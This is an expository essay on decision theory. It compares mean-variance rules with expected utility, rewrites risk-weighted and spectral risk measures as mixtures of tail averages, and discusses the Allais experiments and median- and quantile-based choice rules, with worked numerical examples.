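The expected value of a quadratic utility function depends only on the mean μ and the variance. Johnstone and Lindley note that several writers established the converse, that no other utility function has this property on all lotteries. If an expected utility depends only on the mean and variance, it cannot change when probabilities shift without changing μ or E[x²]. Since expected utility is linear in probabilities, it must then be a weighted sum of μ and E[x²], plus a constant.

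But the formula also contains a −μ² term, so it is not mean minus a constant times variance. Whelan (2026), in *Expected Utility Maximization and the Optimal Portfolio of Risky Assets*, considers the defence only partly correct for this reason. The −μ² cancels the squared mean in the variance, making the expression linear in probabilities. Without it, the trade-off between mean and variance would be constant, whereas under quadratic utility it depends on the portfolio chosen.

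The two rules also choose differently. A quadratic agent values the 0-or-100 gamble at 25 only if a is 87.5. That agent finds a sure 75 as good as a sure 100 and prefers a sure 80 to either, while the mean-variance agent always prefers the larger of two sure amounts. Adding 10 to every payoff raises all mean-variance scores by 10 and does not change their order, but a quadratic agent becomes more cautious as it gets richer. Systematically Biased counts this growing caution among the economically unreasonable features of quadratic utility.

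Exponential utility with normally distributed payoffs does give mean minus a constant times variance. Let u(x) = 1 − exp(−κx), with κ above 0. To average exp(−κx) over a normal distribution, we combine −κx with the exponent of the normal density, −(x − μ)²/(2σ²). Completing the square gives

−(x − μ + κσ²)²/(2σ²) − κμ + κ²σ²/2.

The first term is the exponent of another normal density with the same variance, so it integrates to 1 along with the density's constant factor. The expected utility is therefore

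1 − exp(−κ(μ − κσ²/2)),

which rises whenever μ − (κ/2)σ² rises. The agent ranks normal lotteries exactly as the mean-variance rule does with λ = κ/2.

Among smooth utility functions, only the exponential one ranks all normal lotteries by their mean μ minus a fixed λ times their variance σ². Johnstone and Lindley report John Chipman's result that a function V(σ, μ) is an expected utility on normal lotteries only if its derivative in σ, divided by σ, equals its second derivative in μ. If V is an increasing function h of the score μ − λσ², this condition becomes −2λh′ = h″, whose increasing solutions are exponential, with κ = 2λ. With other utility functions, the rate of trade-off between mean and variance changes from one normal lottery to another.

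The agreement ends when the payoffs are not normal. An agent with κ = 0.02, which corresponds to λ = 0.01, values the 0-or-100 gamble at about 28.3 and the 0-or-120 gamble at about 30.3, so it prefers the second. The mean-variance scores are 25 and 24, so that rule ranks the first higher.

A weaker agreement holds much more widely, for lotteries in any location-scale family. Every payoff in such a family has the form μ + σz, where z has the same distribution for every lottery, with mean 0 and variance 1. Expected utility is the average of u(μ + σz), so it depends only on μ and σ. It rises with μ if the agent likes money. If the agent is also risk-averse, it falls with σ, because a larger σ raises payoffs when z is positive and the agent values extra money less, and lowers them when z is negative and the agent values it more.

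Elliptical distributions extend this idea to several assets, so that every portfolio belongs to the same location-scale family. The normal distribution is elliptical, as are some distributions with much heavier tails. According to Samartzis and Pittis in *On The Equivalence Of The Mean Variance Criterion And Stochastic Dominance Criteria*, preferring a higher mean and a lower variance is equivalent to second-order stochastic dominance under symmetric elliptical distributions. Second-order stochastic dominance ranks one lottery above another when every risk-averse maximiser of expected utility does.

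Researchers dispute how far the result extends to skewed returns. *Rehabilitating Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection* (2023) reports a proof that mean-variance selection is justified if and only if returns follow a particular skewed generalisation of the elliptical family. Samartzis and Pittis reply that for such returns the method may remain valid even if its ranking of two lotteries doesn't match stochastic dominance. Systematically Biased describes work by Benveniste, Kolm and Ritter (2024), who define a class of "mean-variance equivalent" distributions. For any standard utility function and any distribution in the class, the portfolio with the highest expected utility also solves some mean-variance problem. The class includes heavy-tailed distributions and some skewed ones.

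These results are about the best portfolio on a menu. They allow λ to depend on the utility function and the available assets, so outside the exponential case they support (c) rather than (b) for a rule with a constant λ.

### Why the normal family hides the failure

The independence test requires probability mixtures, and a mixture of two normal lotteries is usually not normal. We therefore can't run the test on an agent that only compares normal lotteries.

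The mean-variance agent with λ = 0.01 ranks all normal lotteries exactly as the exponential agent with κ = 0.02 does, but a single mixture brings the failure back. Both agents find a normal lottery with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 50 exactly as good as a sure 25. If each of these options is mixed fifty-fifty with a sure 0, the exponential agent, which maximises expected utility, still finds them equally good and values both mixtures at about 10.95. The mean-variance agent gives the mixture with the sure 25 a score of 10.94 and the mixture with the normal lottery a score of 6.25, so it is not maximising an expected utility.

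Chipman, and later David Baron, argued that risk-averse investors who can buy any fraction of each asset can ignore mixtures, because they prefer the corresponding portfolio. If the assets' returns are jointly normal, the portfolio's return is also normal. This supports mean-variance analysis as a shortcut for someone who already maximises expected utility, but it does not turn the mean-variance rule itself into an expected utility.

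Mixtures also arise without anyone choosing them. A firm's profits may follow one distribution if it wins a lawsuit and another if it loses. Johnstone and Lindley suggest that, on a fully subjective view of probability, every company's stock is a mixture, because so many events beyond the investor's control determine how its payoffs are distributed.

### Borch's paradox

In 1969 the Norwegian insurance theorist Karl Borch used the dominance failure to attack mean-variance analysis as a whole. Economists illustrate the analysis with indifference curves, which join combinations of mean and standard deviation that an investor finds equally good. Borch claimed that such curves cannot exist.

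A mean-variance agent with λ = 0.025 is indifferent between any asset with a mean of 10 and a variance of 225 and any asset with a mean of 20 and a variance of 625, because it gives both a score of 4.375. In Johnstone and Lindley's illustration, ticket A pays 25 or −5 on a fair coin, and ticket B pays 45 or −5. The tickets have exactly those means and variances, so the agent is indifferent between them, even though B is plainly better.

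Borch had a recipe for such pairs. Given two combinations (μ₁, σ₁) and (μ₂, σ₂) in which both numbers differ, let both assets pay the same amount

x = (σ₁μ₂ − σ₂μ₁)/(σ₁ − σ₂)

with chance 1 − p, where

p = (μ₁ − μ₂)²/((μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²).

The required means then determine what each asset pays in the remaining cases, and these payoffs always differ between the two assets. No sensible investor is indifferent between them, so Borch concluded that no two points can lie on the same curve. He continued to teach mean-variance analysis but warned students that it "must not be taken seriously and applied in practice".

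Johnstone and Lindley consider this conclusion too strong. Borch's example rules out indifference between *all* pairs of assets with the given means and variances, but an investor may still reasonably be indifferent between some pairs, such as two normal assets.

Haim Levy and Marshall Sarnat replied in 1969 that investors should first discard every dominated asset and only then compare means and variances. Johnstone and Lindley have no objection to the first step. But if an agent uses a fixed λ in the second, the two steps together can fail to produce a ranking. Suppose λ = 0.01. The agent prefers 0-or-120 to 0-or-100 because it dominates. Mean minus λ times variance is 25 for 0-or-100, 24.5 for a sure 24.5 and 24 for 0-or-120, so the agent also prefers 0-or-100 to the sure 24.5, and the sure 24.5 to 0-or-120. These preferences form a cycle, so the procedure fails even (a). The repair by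 Maccheroni and colleagues avoids cycles because it still gives each lottery a single number.

Baron's reply in 1977 used quadratic utility. If expected utility depends only on mean and variance, the utility function must be quadratic. An investor with quadratic utility can be indifferent between Borch's two assets only if one of them can pay more than a, the payoff at which utility peaks. Borch's examples therefore cannot arise if no asset can pay more than a. Johnstone and Lindley add that limiting the assets' means to less than a would not be enough. With a at 87.5, a quadratic agent is indifferent between a gamble on 0 or 75 and a gamble on 0 or 100, although their means, 37.5 and 50, are well below a.

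Johnstone and Lindley also give their own proof, which does not rely on Borch's pairs. It uses an axiom they name after Buridan, which says that if two assets are equally good, any probability mixture of them is as good as either. The axiom follows from independence. For the sure 25 and the 0-or-100 gamble, the standard deviations and means of the mixtures lie on an arc of the circle with radius 62.5 centred at standard deviation 0 and mean 87.5. An investor who is indifferent between the two lotteries and accepts the axiom must have this arc as an indifference curve, as the quadratic agent above does. The mean-variance agent's curve through the same two lotteries is the parabola μ = 25 + 0.01σ². The fifty-fifty mixture has a standard deviation of 37.5 and a mean of 37.5, but it would need a mean of about 39.1 to lie on the parabola. Johnstone and Lindley show that no continuous function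 that rises with the mean and falls with the standard deviation can rank every possible asset in agreement with the axiom.

### How close the approximation comes

An investor who maximises some other expected utility may still lose little by looking only at means and variances. Suppose the investor has wealth w and the stakes are small compared with it. To second order, the utility of w + x is

u(w) + u′(w)x + ½u″(w)x².

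The ratio r = −u″(w)/u′(w) measures risk aversion. If we average and divide by u′(w), the lottery adds about μ − (r/2)(σ² + μ²) to utility, while a sure amount c adds about c − (r/2)c². The certainty equivalent is the c that makes these equal. If c is close to μ, the μ² and c² terms almost cancel, so the certainty equivalent is about μ − (r/2)σ², which is a mean-variance score with λ = r/2.

With logarithmic utility and wealth of 1,000, r is 0.001. The exact certainty equivalent of the 0-or-100 gamble is about 48.81, and the formula gives 48.75. For a fifty-fifty gamble on 0 or 10,000, the exact value is about 2,317 and the formula gives −7,500. The accuracy of the approximation therefore depends on the size of the stakes, and we need to test it on real portfolios to see whether their stakes are small enough.

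In 1979, Levy and Harry Markowitz, the founder of mean-variance portfolio theory, found that, for various utility functions, an investor choosing from a finite list of historical return distributions could typically do very well knowing only the mean and variance of each. Kroll, Levy and Markowitz (1984), in *Mean‐Variance Versus Direct Utility Maximization*, examined whether this also holds when the investor can choose any of the infinitely many portfolios that can be formed from a set of assets.

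Whelan expands utility around the wealth the investor would have from the risk-free asset alone and keeps the μ² term. This gives a formula for the best portfolio that does not assume normal returns or quadratic utility. The resulting portfolio holds the risky assets in the same proportions as the mean-variance solution but invests less in them overall. Whelan tested the formula on investors with constant relative risk aversion, who keep the same share of their wealth in risky assets as they grow richer. Over a wide range of plausible risk aversion, it achieved at least 95% of the utility gain from switching from an equally weighted portfolio to the numerical optimum.

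The difference in the total amount invested depends on the Sharpe ratio, the expected return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation. In one of Whelan's examples, with a ratio of 0.5, the mean-variance rule puts about 83% of wealth in the risky asset and his formula puts 67% there. At a ratio of 1, the shares are about 167% and 83%, so only the mean-variance investor borrows. Monthly US data from 1926 to 2026 give much lower ratios. The highest attainable squared ratio is about 0.028 for stocks and government bonds and 0.033 for ten industry portfolios, so the amounts invested differ by only about 3%.

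The approximation may also hold over longer periods, where compounding makes returns more skewed. *The Mean-Variance Paradigm Is Almost Universal* (Levy, 2026) reports that with the utility functions economists commonly use, the loss from choosing an efficient mean-variance portfolio is negligible, even for skewed returns and long horizons. An efficient portfolio is one whose mean cannot be raised without raising its variance. Levy also argues in *The Mean–Variance Rule and Expected Utility* that portfolios built from short-horizon data can serve long-term investors who buy and hold them.

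In Levy's 2026 comparison, an investor with a utility function looks for a good portfolio among the efficient ones. Different utility functions may lead to different efficient portfolios, and the same function may imply a different λ when the available assets change. A small loss on such menus is a good reason for an expected-utility maximiser to use mean-variance methods, but it does not provide a utility function for an agent who keeps λ at 0.01 on every menu and turns down the free ticket.

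## Rewriting risk-weighted and quantile rules as averages of tail averages

The risk-weighted agent from the comparison of three agents violates independence, so no expected utility reproduces its choices. Its rule is still a weighted mixture of tail averages, which range from the average outcome in the worst 5% of cases, through the average in the worst half, to the mean of all cases. The weights are positive, add up to one and stay the same for every lottery, so the rule is a mixture in a more literal sense than mean minus variance.

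### Adding up the gains

The calculation starts from the worst outcome, which the agent is sure to reach or exceed, and adds each possible improvement in turn. Order the outcomes from worst to best as x₁, …, xₙ, and let Pᵢ be the chance of getting at least xᵢ. A risk function r transforms each of these chances. The value of the lottery is

u(x₁) + r(P₂)(u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + … + r(Pₙ)(u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)).

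Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs* uses a gamble that pays $1 with chance ½, $2 with chance ¼ and $4 with chance ¼. The agent gets $1 for certain, has a ½ chance of at least $1 more, and has a ¼ chance of a further $2. If utility equals money and r(p) = p, the gamble's value is 1 + ½ + ½ = 2, which is the mean. If r(p) = p², the value is 1 + ¼ + ⅛ = 1.375.

The function r must satisfy r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and must never decrease as p rises. If r(p) = p, the rule is expected utility. A convex r, which rises more and more steeply, makes the agent risk-averse because uncertain gains get less weight than their probability. The agent considers only the worst outcome if r is 0 everywhere except at 1, and only the best outcome if r is 1 everywhere except at 0.

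Since r never decreases, a higher chance of a better outcome never lowers a gamble's value. An agent with r(p) = p² therefore values the free ticket at 0.02 and keeps it, while the mean-variance agent would pay to avoid it.

John Quiggin published a rule of this form in 1982, called anticipated utility, which takes the probabilities as given. Menahem Yaari's dual theory of 1987 makes utility equal to money, so r alone determines the agent's attitude to risk. David Schmeidler and Itzhak Gilboa developed Choquet expected utility, a related theory that attaches weights directly to events, for agents who may lack sharp probabilities. Economists call such rules rank-dependent because an outcome's weight depends on its place in the order. Buchak's version, risk-weighted expected utility, gives the agent subjective probabilities and a separate r, so an event's weight can differ from the probability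 the agent assigns to it.

### A third attitude beside belief and desire

Buchak uses an example to argue that r is needed even though a curved utility function already produces caution. Alice and Bob both prefer a sure $50 to a coin flip between $0 and $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather have $50 guaranteed than risk ending up with nothing. Expected utility can represent Bob's choice only by giving him a utility function like Alice's.

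Many philosophers see no error in that, because they think that choices define utility and that Bob's own account of his motives is irrelevant. Buchak replies that attributing the wrong motive to someone leads to wrong predictions about their other choices, and cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose a person turns down a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110, whatever her wealth. If she maximises expected utility and is risk-averse throughout, she must also turn down a coin flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any amount of money. Buchak assumes that nobody has such preferences.

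A risk function avoids the implication. Let utility equal money and let r(½) be 0.47. The first coin flip is worth −100 + 0.47 × 210, or −1.30, so the agent declines it. A coin flip between losing $1,000 and gaining $1,200 is worth −1,000 + 0.47 × 2,200, or +34, so the agent accepts it.

In Buchak's terms, r measures how an agent structures the realisation of its aims. Two people can agree on the value of every sum of money and on every probability, and still disagree about whether a guaranteed moderate sum or a chance at a large one is the better way to pursue money. She holds that r is neither a belief nor a desire, since the probabilities already measure how likely the agent thinks things are to go well, and r isn't a wish for more or less risk in the world. Her theorem derives the utilities, the probabilities and r from preferences that meet certain axioms, so an observer can in principle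 tell the three apart.

The main dispute is whether this attitude is rational. Expected-utility theorists hold that r(p) = p is the only rational choice. Buchak claims that rationality allows different choices of r, just as it allows people to care about money to different degrees.

### From gains to quantiles

The same value is also a weighted average of the outcomes' utilities. Collecting the terms that contain each u(xᵢ) gives xᵢ the weight r(Pᵢ) − r(Pᵢ₊₁), where Pₙ₊₁ is 0. These weights add up to 1. For a fifty-fifty gamble with r(p) = p², the worse outcome gets weight 1 − ¼ = ¾ and the better one gets ¼.

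An outcome's weight depends on its rank in the gamble as well as its probability. In fifty-fifty gambles, 50 has a weight of ¾ when the other outcome is 100, and ¼ when the other outcome is 0. In an expected utility, its weight would be ½ in both gambles.

A risk-weighted rule attaches weights to positions in the order of payoffs. If we order a lottery's cases from worst to best and give each a position t between 0 and 1, the payoff at position t is the lottery's t-quantile, so the quantile at ½ is the median. If r is smooth, the lottery's value is the average of its quantiles (or of their utilities, if utility is not equal to money), weighted by the density r′(1 − t). For r(p) = p², the density is 2(1 − t) for every lottery, which falls linearly from 2 at the worst quantile to 0 at the best.

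With r(p) = p², the value is also the expected lower payoff from two independent draws of the lottery, because if one draw pays at least x with probability p, both do with probability p². This expectation is the rule's quadratic form.

### From quantiles to tail averages

T(α) is the average payoff over the worst fraction α of cases. If that fraction includes only part of an outcome's probability, we count only that part. In the worst three quarters of the 0-or-100 gamble, two thirds of the cases pay 0 and one third pay 100, so T(¾) is about 33.3.

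Each of the two draws corresponds to a random position between 0 and 1. If the higher position is α, the lower one is equally likely to be anywhere below α, so the expected lower payoff is T(α). The higher position has density 2α. The rule with r(p) = p² is therefore an average of the tail averages T(α), weighted by the density 2α.

We can check this on the 0-or-100 gamble. T(α) is 0 for α up to ½ and 100(α − ½)/α above that. Multiplying the second expression by 2α gives 200(α − ½), which rises from 0 at α = ½ to 100 at α = 1. The area under it is a triangle with base ½ and height 100, so the value is again 25.

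For other smooth convex functions, the density on T(α) is α times r″(1 − α), and the mean gets an additional weight of r′(0). For example, with r(p) = (p + p²)/2, half the weight is on the mean and the other half is spread over the tail averages with density α. If r is concave anywhere, some of these weights are negative, so the rule is not an average of tail averages.

The same description can also cover an investor who trades return against safety. Suppose she scores a portfolio by three quarters of its mean plus one quarter of its average over the worst 5% of cases. The mean is T(1), the average over all cases, so her score is a mixture of two tail averages. *Portfolio Optimization with Spectral Measures of Risk* shows more generally that optimising reward under a limit on risk is equivalent to minimising a single measure that interpolates between reward and risk.

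The listener who calls every rule a weighted mixture is right about these rules. Each is a mixture of tail averages, and one fixed set of trade-off weights reproduces it on every menu. No utility function over outcomes does this, because a tail average is not linear in probabilities. Changing one outcome's probability changes which cases count as the worst. The answer on (b) therefore depends on whether the weights apply to tail averages or to outcomes.

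### Which rules are mixtures of this kind

Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, asked when a weighted average of quantiles makes a sensible measure of risk. Researchers in finance call a measure coherent if it meets four conditions. Stated for value instead of risk, which reverses the sign, they are:

- A lottery that pays at least as much in every state has at least as high a value.
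- Two lotteries held together are worth at least as much as the sum of their separate values.
- Multiplying every payoff by a positive number multiplies the value by that number.
- Adding a sure amount to every payoff adds that amount to the value.

Acerbi proved that an average of quantiles with density φ(t) is coherent if and only if φ is never negative, never increases from worse quantiles to better ones, and integrates to 1. The density 2(1 − t) meets all three conditions. Acerbi calls the coherent averages spectral measures, and they are exactly the mixtures of tail averages.

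Acerbi proves that the conditions are necessary by constructing counterexamples. If φ were negative over some range of positions, raising the payoffs there would lower the value. If φ rose somewhere, some pair of portfolios would have a combined value below the sum of their separate values, so the measure would penalise diversification.

A single quantile puts all its weight at one position and fails the second condition. Take two independent gambles that each pay 100 with a 60% chance and 0 otherwise. Each has a median of 100. Together they pay 200 only 36% of the time, and their median is still 100. The median rule therefore values the pair at half the sum of their separate values. Banks' value at risk is also a quantile, usually one far down the tail. Acerbi criticises it for depending only on where the tail begins and ignoring the size of the losses in it.

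In 2001, Shigeo Kusuoka published a theorem that applies to risk measures without assuming they are averages of quantiles. *Quantifying the degree of risk aversion of spectral risk measures* (van Beesten, 2024) states that, for bounded losses, every coherent measure that depends only on outcomes and their probabilities is the worst case over some set of mixtures of tail averages. The probability space must have no atoms, which means that any event with positive probability can be split into less likely ones. *Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement* (2021) also requires the Fatou property, a continuity condition it describes as nonrestrictive.

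The set needs only one mixture if the measure is also comonotone additive, which means that the value of holding two comonotone payoffs together equals the sum of their separate values. Two payoffs are comonotone if they never move in opposite directions from one state to another, so neither hedges the other. *Uniqueness of Kusuoka Representations* (2012) reports that this single mixture is unique, whereas a measure that needs several mixtures can be represented by more than one set of them.

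If a rule needs more than one mixture of tail averages, its weights vary from lottery to lottery. Suppose an agent gives each lottery the lower of two scores: the average over the worst half of outcomes, and the midpoint between the mean and the worst outcome. For a fifty-fifty gamble on 0 or 100, the scores are 0 and 25, so the agent uses the first. If the chance of 100 rises to 99%, the scores are 98 and 49.5, so the agent uses the second. The rule is still a single function that ranks all lotteries, but no single mixture of tail averages reproduces it.

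Because these rules are comonotone additive, they are linear in certain payoff mixtures. This property replaces independence, which makes expected utility linear in probability mixtures. Holding half a share of the 0-or-100 gamble and half a share of a sure 100 pays 50 or 100. With r(p) = p², this is worth 62.5, halfway between the gamble's value of 25 and the sure 100. Flipping a coin between the gamble and the sure 100 gives a 75% chance of 100, which is worth 56.25. Van Beesten traces the representation to Yaari's theory, whose axioms are dual to von Neumann and Morgenstern's in this sense.

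We can also use the weights on tail averages to compare how cautious two agents are. Van Beesten assigns each spectral measure a degree of risk aversion between 0 and 1, scaled so that the average over the worst fraction α has degree 1 − α. The degree depends on a parameter that sets how much influence the most cautious parts of the mixture have. For r(p) = p², one choice of the parameter gives a degree of ⅓, the same as the average over the worst two thirds, and another gives ½.

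Two rules of equal degree can still lead to different choices. Averaging over the worst two thirds and using r(p) = p² both give the 0-or-100 gamble a value of 25 when the chance of 100 is 50%. If that chance falls to 30%, the tail average gives a value of 0 and r(p) = p² gives 9.

### The Allais choices

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices that became the best-known objection to expected utility. In Buchak's version, which uses dollars, the first choice is between L1 and L2, and the second is between L3 and L4. Many people choose L1 and L4. The last two columns of the table assume a utility of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million.

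| Lottery | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing | Expected utility | Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 10% | – | 90% | 0.20 | 0.0200 |
| L2 | – | 11% | 89% | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| L3 | 10% | 89% | 1% | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| L4 | – | 100% | – | 1.00 | 1.0000 |

With these utilities, L1 and L3 have the higher expected utility in their pairs. No choice of utilities would give L1 and L4 the higher expected utility instead. If the utility of nothing is 0, preferring L1 to L2 requires 0.1u($5m) > 0.11u($1m), and preferring L4 to L3 requires the reverse, 0.11u($1m) > 0.1u($5m). The two pairs differ only in a shared 89% chance, which yields nothing in the first pair and $1 million in the second, so preferring both L1 and L4 violates independence.

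The risk-weighted rule produces the common pattern of choices. Raising the chance of at least $1 million from 99% to 100% adds 1 − 0.9801 = 0.0199 to the transformed probability, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds only 0.0021. The increase to certainty therefore outweighs the chance at $5 million in the second choice, but an increase of the same size has little effect in the first.

The pattern still depends on the utilities. If $5 million is worth k times as much as $1 million, an agent with r(p) = p² chooses both L1 and L4 only when k is between 1.21 and 2.99. An agent whose utility equals money has k = 5 and chooses L3 over L1, since 0.9801 + 0.01 × 4 is more than 1. At these stakes, the pattern therefore requires diminishing utility as well as squared probabilities. A defender of expected utility may instead redescribe the outcomes, for example by treating winning nothing in L3 as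 worse than winning nothing elsewhere, because the agent passed up a sure million.

### How robust the pattern is

Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the Allais pattern fragile. It tends to appear when the payoffs are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top prize, and when participants see a plain list of probabilities instead of a lottery in stages. Economists had long treated the pattern as settled, and it prompted many alternatives to expected utility.

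Results vary widely across the 83 experiments and 9,152 observations in an earlier manuscript by Blavatskyy and colleagues. In John Conlisk's 1989 experiment with hypothetical payoffs in the millions, 43.6% of 236 participants showed the Allais pattern, 6.8% showed the reverse, and 49.6% chose consistently with expected utility. In Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller's laboratory experiment with small payoffs, only 4 of 79 participants violated expected utility in either direction when the money was hypothetical, and 6 of 74 did when it was real.

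However, the pattern sometimes persists when the stakes are real but small. In a 1991 experiment by Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden, where the top prize was worth about $26 in 2010 dollars, 35.6% of the 160 participants showed the pattern and 8.8% showed the reverse.

Huck and Müller's results also show why researchers should report both how often people violate expected utility and in which direction. The Allais pattern was significantly more common than its reverse in every treatment, including those where more than nine in ten participants conformed to the theory.

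The reversals bear more directly on r. In Allais's numbers, the riskier option moves 11 percentage points of probability from the middle prize, 10 to the top prize and 1 to nothing. When experimenters split the moved probability equally, the reverse pattern tends to become the more common one. Suppose participants first choose between a sure middle prize and a gamble with a 10% chance of the top prize, an 80% chance of the middle prize and a 10% chance of nothing. They then choose between a 20% chance of the middle prize and a 10% chance of the top prize. In the reverse pattern, they take the gamble in the first choice and the 20% chance of the middle prize in the second.

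Under a risk-weighted rule, these two choices together require r(0.2) − r(0.1) to exceed 1 − r(0.9). A convex r can't satisfy this, because it is at least as steep near 1 as near 0. An r that is steep at both ends and flatter in the middle could produce both the original pattern and its reverse. But that r is not convex, so the rule could not be rewritten as an average of tail averages with positive weights.

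Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2025), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, examined Allais's other famous example, using 14,909 observations from 143 designs in 39 articles. In the common-ratio effect, someone prefers a sure prize to, say, an 80% chance of a larger one but, when both chances are cut to a quarter of their original values, prefers a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. Again, the effect depends systematically on the design of the experiment.

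The function r(p) = p² cannot produce the common-ratio effect, because squaring turns the common factor of ¼ into a common factor of 1/16, which leaves the order of the two options unchanged. An observer who fitted this r to someone's Allais choices could therefore predict that person's common-ratio choices wrongly.

Rank may not drive the choices even where the patterns appear. Stecher (2020) and his co-authors attribute the Allais pattern to an aversion to receiving nothing. L4 is the only one of the four lotteries that rules out receiving nothing, so this aversion could explain its appeal without any preference for certainty. Their laboratory experiments supported this explanation and gave little or no evidence for a special attraction to certainty. A risk function depends only on probabilities and order, so it gives zero no special role.

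The Allais questions test weighting by rank only indirectly, because each pair changes probabilities as well as ranks. An experimenter can isolate the effect of rank by keeping the probabilities fixed and moving one payoff past another. With three equally likely payoffs and r(p) = p², the weights from worst to best are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. If the payoffs are 20, 30 and 100, an extra dollar on the 20 adds about 56 cents to the value. Once that payoff passes 30, an extra dollar adds only about 33 cents. Under expected utility with a smooth utility function, the value of an extra dollar would not change abruptly at 30.

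### The median and the mean of quantiles

The median rule puts all the weight on one quantile. It is a risk-weighted rule in which r is 0 for chances up to one half and 1 above that. This step function is not convex, so the median is not a mixture of tail averages with positive weights.

Stuart Armstrong defended choosing the option with the best median outcome in *Median utility rather than mean?*, a post on LessWrong. The rule needs only a ranking of outcomes, not numbers for how good they are. It also resists Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for a small payment and promises an astronomically large reward. An expected-utility maximiser may have to pay, however small the chance that the promise is true. A median maximiser refuses because such a small chance does not affect the median.

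Applied to one choice at a time, the rule recommends never wearing a seatbelt, since the chance of a fatal accident is far below one half. Armstrong proposes choosing a policy for a whole life at once. With enough different dangers, taking no precautions would push the total risk of death above one half, so the policy with the best median includes many precautions. He concedes that the agent would still stop adding precautions once the risk of death was just under 50%. He then includes serious and light injuries, which are more frequent, to bring the agent closer to ordinary prudence. Choosing a policy once also lets him set independence aside, although the agent must then carry out the policy as its choices arise.

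Grouping choices can greatly change what someone who maximises the median will do. Suppose a ticket costs 30 and has a 40% chance of paying 100, so its mean profit is 10. A median maximiser refuses a single ticket, because its median profit is −30. If offered up to ten independent tickets, they buy nine, which have a median of four wins and a profit of 130. A tenth ticket would cost another 30 and leave the median at four wins. Someone who maximises the mean buys all ten.

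Armstrong supports the general point by noting that the mean and median of a distribution never differ by more than its mean absolute deviation, the average distance from the mean. As independent choices accumulate, this deviation usually shrinks relative to the total, so choosing by the mean and choosing by the median come to agree. A reader objected that heavy tails can prevent this convergence. The result also does not protect against a single catastrophe that outweighs everything else. Another reader imagined a policy whose median result is one pony, but which could also produce two ponies or convert the universe into paperclips.

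The median rule doesn't always get the agent better outcomes at least half the time, although one defender of the rule claimed that it does. Suppose one option pays 5, 10 and 0 in three equally likely states, and another pays 6, 0 and 1. The first has a median of 5 and the second a median of 1, but the second pays more in two of the three states. The median rule maximises only the level that the agent has at least an even chance of reaching.

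Prompted by a comment from the reader Houshalter, Stuart Armstrong (2015), in *Mean of quantiles*, proposed a compromise that averages the lower quartile, the median and the upper quartile, or more generally the n − 1 points that divide the distribution into n equal parts. He asked whether this average approaches the mean as n grows. A commenter, gjm, answered that it does whenever the mean exists, because the equally weighted average of all quantiles is the mean. The commenter also pointed to a similar established measure, the statistician John Tukey's trimean, which counts the median twice.

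For the three-quartile rule, r is a step function with equal steps at ¼, ½ and ¾. Outcomes below the lower quartile don't affect the value, so a 24% chance of ruin makes no difference. Increasing n divides the distribution more finely, which makes rarer events count. A loss with a 1% chance starts to count once n reaches 100, and Armstrong notes that the agent pays Pascal's mugger if n is large enough.

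Another commenter, Lumifer, asked what would make one compromise better than another. Houshalter replied that the choice is partly subjective, since there is no objective way to reduce a distribution to a single number. Houshalter was also unsure whether someone who thinks an outcome is a thousand times more desirable must accept a bet on it at thousand-to-one odds.

AlexMennen argued that von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities need not measure how good an agent thinks each outcome is, since they are derived from its choices between bets. An agent may think the goodness of a world is proportional to the number of happy people in it and still maximise the expectation of a curved function of that number, just as the square-root agent maximises the expected square root of its money. The three-quartile rule matches no expected utility, because its value, like the median, can jump when probabilities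 change smoothly, while expected utility changes smoothly with them.

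## Rewriting a rule as the best or worst case of many expected utilities

Mean minus variance and the risk-weighted rule with r(p) = p² each equal the highest value in a large family of expected utilities, though neither matches any single one. This is because a smooth convex function, one that bends upwards, never falls below any of its tangents, so at every point it equals the highest of them. A concave function bends downwards and equals the lowest of its tangents.

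Expected utility is linear in probabilities, so if a rule's score is a curve over probabilities, the tangents to that curve are expected utilities. With λ = 0.01, a gamble that gives 100 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a mean-variance score of 100p². The tangent to this curve at p = c/100 is the line 2cp − 0.01c².

| | p = ¼ | p = ½ | p = ¾ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent for c = 25 | 6.25 | 18.75 | 31.25 |
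| Tangent for c = 50 | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| Tangent for c = 75 | −18.75 | 18.75 | 56.25 |
| Score, 100p² | 6.25 | 25 | 56.25 |

In each column the highest tangent gives the score exactly, and it is a different tangent each time.

### Mean minus variance as a maximum and as a minimum

The same works for any lottery. Fix a number c and give each payoff x the utility x − λ(x − c)². The squared distance from c averages to σ² + (μ − c)², so the expected utility is

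μ − λσ² − λ(μ − c)².

The last term is zero when c equals the mean and lowers the total otherwise. Hence

μ − λσ² = the maximum over c of E[x − λ(x − c)²].

For the fifty-fifty gamble on 0 or 100, c = 50 gives the score of 25, while c = 0 and c = 100 both give 0.

We can also hold the probabilities of the states fixed and treat the score as a function of the lottery's payoff in each state. Variance is convex in the payoffs, so subtracting it makes the score concave, and a concave function equals the minimum of its tangents. Each tangent is now a weighted sum of payoffs plus a constant, which we can interpret as the mean under altered probabilities plus a penalty for altering them.

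To find the weights, multiply the probability of each state by a factor w. The average of w must be 1, so that the new probabilities still add up to 1. Then choose w to minimise

E[wx] + E[(w − 1)²]/(4λ).

At the minimum, x + (w − 1)/(2λ) must be the same in every state, because otherwise moving weight from a state where it is high to one where it is low would reduce the total. So w = 1 − 2λ(x − k) for some constant k, and w averages to 1 only if k is the mean:

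w = 1 − 2λ(x − μ).

The reweighted mean is then μ − 2λσ² and the penalty is λσ², which add up to the mean-variance score. In the 0-or-100 gamble, w is 2 for the payoff of 0 and 0 for the payoff of 100. The agent scores the gamble as if it were certain to pay 0, then adds a penalty of 25.

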